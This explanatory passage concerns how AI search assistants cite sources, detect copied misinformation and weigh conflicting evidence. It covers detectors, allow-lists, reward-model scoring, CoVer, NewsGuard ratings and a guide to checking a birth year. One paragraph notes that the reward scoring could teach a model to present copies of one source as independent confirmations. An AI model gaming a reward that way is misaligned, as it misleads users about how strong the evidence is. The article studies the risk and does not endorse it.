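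Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies. Their software grouped articles that shared many five-word sequences and showed the model only the earliest from each group. In a simulated news stream, this lowered the four models' acceptance rate for copied lies by 10–24 percentage points and for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

This detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an AI model had reworded. For those, Metales and colleagues compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two reports:

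novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

A text with novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the reports that journalists had reworked from the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details of their own.

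Both detectors would probably miss the connection between the three pages about Dora Quillane. The newspaper profile, IMDb biography and Wikipedia article share little wording and contain different details, although all three took the birth year from the same press notes. To find that shared source, a detector would have to trace the birth year itself rather than compare whole pages.

### Allow-lists and licensing deals

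An allow-list limits an assistant to approved sites, which keeps out new fake news sites that a blocklist could miss. NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws on 12,000 publishers that the company's analysts consider reliable, about a third of the sources it has rated.

The same rule excludes every good site that nobody has reviewed. A list of news publishers wouldn't include the register of births, but it could easily include the newspaper that got Quillane's age wrong. Better sources also don't guarantee faithful citations. In Seo and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 chose the most suitable pages but often cited them for claims they didn't contain.

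Licensing deals improve access but do not guarantee quality, since OpenAI has paid for Reddit's posts as well as The Atlantic's articles. The deals also cost money and favour publishers large enough to negotiate them.

### Training models to notice conflicts

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, score how well an answer uses its sources, whether or not the answer is right. They first examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a check for correctness. A third of these answers cited several links that led back to the same original source.

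They then trained a small model to give these scores, and used it to reward another model, Qwen3-8B, for writing better answers from a fixed set of pages. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged answers to 512 questions before and after the training. Each answer's score depends on the first check it fails:

| Score | Result | Yuanbao | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
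| 1 | No citation to a real, relevant page | 9.0% | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| 2 | Only one source for the main claim | 1.6% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | Several links, but one origin | 33.2% | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | Overlooks a conflict between sources | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| 5 | Misstates what the sources agree on, or doesn't explain who disagrees | 9.8% | 10.4% | 24.0% |
| 6 | Weighs the conflicting sources badly | 0.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
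| 7 | Passes every check | 33.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Qwen's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 after training, mostly because it learned to cite several sources. Among answers that passed the first two checks, the average rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, and the share that relied on a single origin fell from 43% to 35%. That improvement is modest, and the comparison is rough because many more answers passed those checks after training. The reward didn't measure correctness, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the answers became more accurate.

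The scoring can also favour a wrong answer. An assistant that correctly gives Quillane's birth year as 1976 and cites only the register gets a 2, while one that wrongly gives 1979 and cites the newspaper, Wikipedia and IMDb gets a 3. When all the pages on a subject share one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, so a model could learn to present copies as independent sources.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, handle conflicts with a series of instructions to a language model instead of extra training. The model marks each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It also gives four marks from 0 to 1, for how directly the evidence addresses the claim, how well the names, dates and numbers match, how trustworthy the channel is, and how much factual content there is. The average is the evidence's quality, *q*, and the side with the higher total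 wins:

support = Σ q of supporting evidence

refutation = Σ q of refuting evidence

A tie between supporting and refuting evidence counts as a refutation. If the supporting evidence outweighs the refuting evidence, the model checks the evidence again and rejects anything that only quotes the claim or repeats a rumour.

CoVer correctly classified 86.0% of disputed posts on the social network X, judged by how users had rated one another's corrections. A program that refuted every post would have scored almost as well, because 81.5% of the posts in the full collection were ones that CoVer should have refuted. CoVer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on misleading and sound posts, was only 64.5%. If the test posts had the same mix as the full collection, CoVer correctly refuted about 99% of the misleading posts but supported only about 30% of the sound ones.

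Several copies of an error can still outweigh a better source. If the three pages that give 1979 each have a quality of 0.7 and the register has 0.95, the wrong year scores 2.1 and the right one 0.95. The final check might reject a page that quotes Quillane's publicist, but probably not one that states 1979 as fact.

### Checking the draft and declining to answer

An assistant can also compare its draft with the retrieved pages and withhold anything they don't support. Hwang and colleagues included such a check in their system and tested it on trivia questions with a small Llama model. When the retrieved pages were irrelevant, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 51% to 91% with the check. Invented answers fell from 23% to 5%, but correct answers from the model's memory also fell, from 26% to 4%.

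The check made little difference when the pages were wrong, because the false answers still matched the pages. The model repeated those answers 76% of the time without the check and 71% with it.

To catch such errors, an assistant would need to follow a page's references. It could open the newspaper profile cited in Quillane's Wikipedia article and see that the reporter doesn't explain where the year came from. Even if it found nothing better, it could link to the profile and write "according to a newspaper profile" instead of presenting three links as three confirmations. This takes extra time, and the original may be behind a paywall or no longer online. Zhao and colleagues' experiment couldn't test following references because they didn't let the model open any more pages.

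Declining to answer is safer when the evidence is weak, but chatbots now do it less often. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports that the chatbots had stopped refusing when they lacked enough information. Companies also gave more chatbots live web search over this period, so fewer refusals may not explain the whole increase.

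Repeating a claim can also stop a model from declining to answer. When Metales and colleagues allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims after one report, 41% after three identical reprints, and none after three reports with different wording.

### Ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension now shows reliability scores beside the rated sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. OpenAI and Google don't supply the scores, so users have to install the extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a two-week free trial. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 and advises "maximum caution". People who use ChatGPT's phone app presumably don't see the scores.

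NewsGuard's announcement doesn't report any test of whether the ratings change what users believe or do. The best evidence comes from an earlier version of the extension, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly chose some participants and paid them to install the extension in May and June 2020. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968.

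After about three weeks, the labels had no detectable average effect on how much unreliable news people read. They also didn't reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Most participants had little room to improve, since more than 65% hadn't visited an unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment.

Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability of what they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. That group had only about 97 people, and Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

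The ratings could work differently in a chatbot. In 2020 a red shield could discourage someone from opening a bad article, but a chatbot's user has usually read the answer by the time they notice the score. The experiment didn't test whether a low score would then make them doubt the answer. High scores could even do harm. If the newspaper that profiled Quillane scores 80, its rating would make the wrong birth year look more reliable.

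Simpler signals about sources have had small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw source icons below the answer, others saw the chatbot's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. The icons did slightly better than some of the confidence displays, but ratings often didn't differ from the control group's. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. They couldn't click on the icons, which showed only that sources existed, not whether they were reliable.

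Information about the answer itself may help more. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was better. People chose the better answer more often when they saw where its information came from, how well the sources supported it, or how much of the subject it covered. How clear and useful the answer seemed and what people already knew also influenced their choices.

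An assistant could also label each link by type, such as "official record", "newspaper interview" or "database that the public edits". For a birth date, "newspaper interview" would be more informative than a score of 80, because it suggests that the year may have come from the actor. The labels would be easy to add, but software would sometimes mistake an advertisement for a news report.

Companies could also publish a dated notice whenever they change how an assistant finds or chooses sources. Such a notice might have explained why Reddit nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's citations in August 2026. But a detailed notice would also help marketers manipulate the results, so companies may be willing to announce only that something changed and which kinds of source it affected. No published study appears to have tested either remedy.

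### How to check a birth year

A reader who wants to check the claim that Quillane was born in 1979 can do it in six steps:

1. **Open each link and search the page for "1979".** Make sure the page is about the right Dora Quillane and gives 1979 as the year of birth, not the year of a film.
2. **Look for the page's own source.** Wikipedia's footnote leads to the newspaper profile. IMDb shows no source, and the profile doesn't explain where the reporter got the year.
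3. **Compare the dates.** If Wikipedia's history shows that an editor added the year after the profile came out, and the footnote cites the profile, count the two pages as one source. IMDb may have used the profile too, so it shouldn't count as confirmation.
4. **Search for the earliest record made for another purpose.** This might be the register of births, a school record or a local newspaper's report on a youth theatre. Search for "Dora Quillane birth record" rather than "Dora Quillane 1979".
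5. **Check that the record is about the same person.** The place of birth and the parents' names should match what is known about the actor. Someone else may have the same name.
6. **Write down only what the evidence supports.** If the register matches, the answer is 1976. If the register is closed to the public, a fair answer is "born in 1979, according to a newspaper profile; no independent record found".

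The fourth step matters because a careless search can be worse than not searching. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who search online to check a false news story can end up more likely to believe it.

Few claims need this much work. The first step is enough for a pub quiz. A reader checking the claim that Quillane's asthma drug has no side effects should skip the articles about the actor and look up the drug's official leaflet.

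### The dispute over filtering

Supporters of strict filtering can point to fake local news sites, state propaganda and pages that nobody checked before publication. An assistant that never reads such a site can't repeat its claims. The case is strongest in medicine, where errors can be dangerous and good official sources are usually available.

Critics object to the power that filtering gives to assistant makers and raters. A publisher that drops off a widely used list could lose many readers, and small publishers may never have been on it. NewsGuard rates publishers, sells those ratings, and runs a chatbot that draws only on publishers it has approved. The company therefore profits when others rely on its judgment, though this doesn't mean its ratings are wrong. NewsGuard does give publishers its reasons for a low score, which OpenAI doesn't do for ChatGPT's rankings.

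Strict rules also remove accurate information about minor subjects. In one simulation by Metales and colleagues, the system accepted a claim only if it appeared in two apparently independent groups of reports. The system accepted 80% of all true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, but only 22% when four-fifths did. It also accepted more than 40% of the copied lies, because its detector sometimes mistook a copy for a new source.

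Ranking weak pages lower avoids some of this damage. If a fan site has the only page about Quillane's early stage career, that page will still rank first after the system multiplies its relevance by a weight of 0.2, because it has no competitors. An allow-list would probably remove it. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and a publisher ranked fortieth is hardly better off than one that is blocked. Whoever sets the weights should therefore publish them with reasons and let publishers challenge them.

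The evidence favours blocking sites that invent stories or hide who runs them, and using strict lists for questions such as drug doses. For most other subjects, ranking weak sources lower and labelling them clearly seems better than excluding them. Suppose a fan posts, without evidence, that Quillane was born in 1976. An assistant shouldn't give that year based on the post alone. But if a filter removes the post, nothing in the search results contradicts 1979, and neither the assistant nor the reader has any reason to look for the register.
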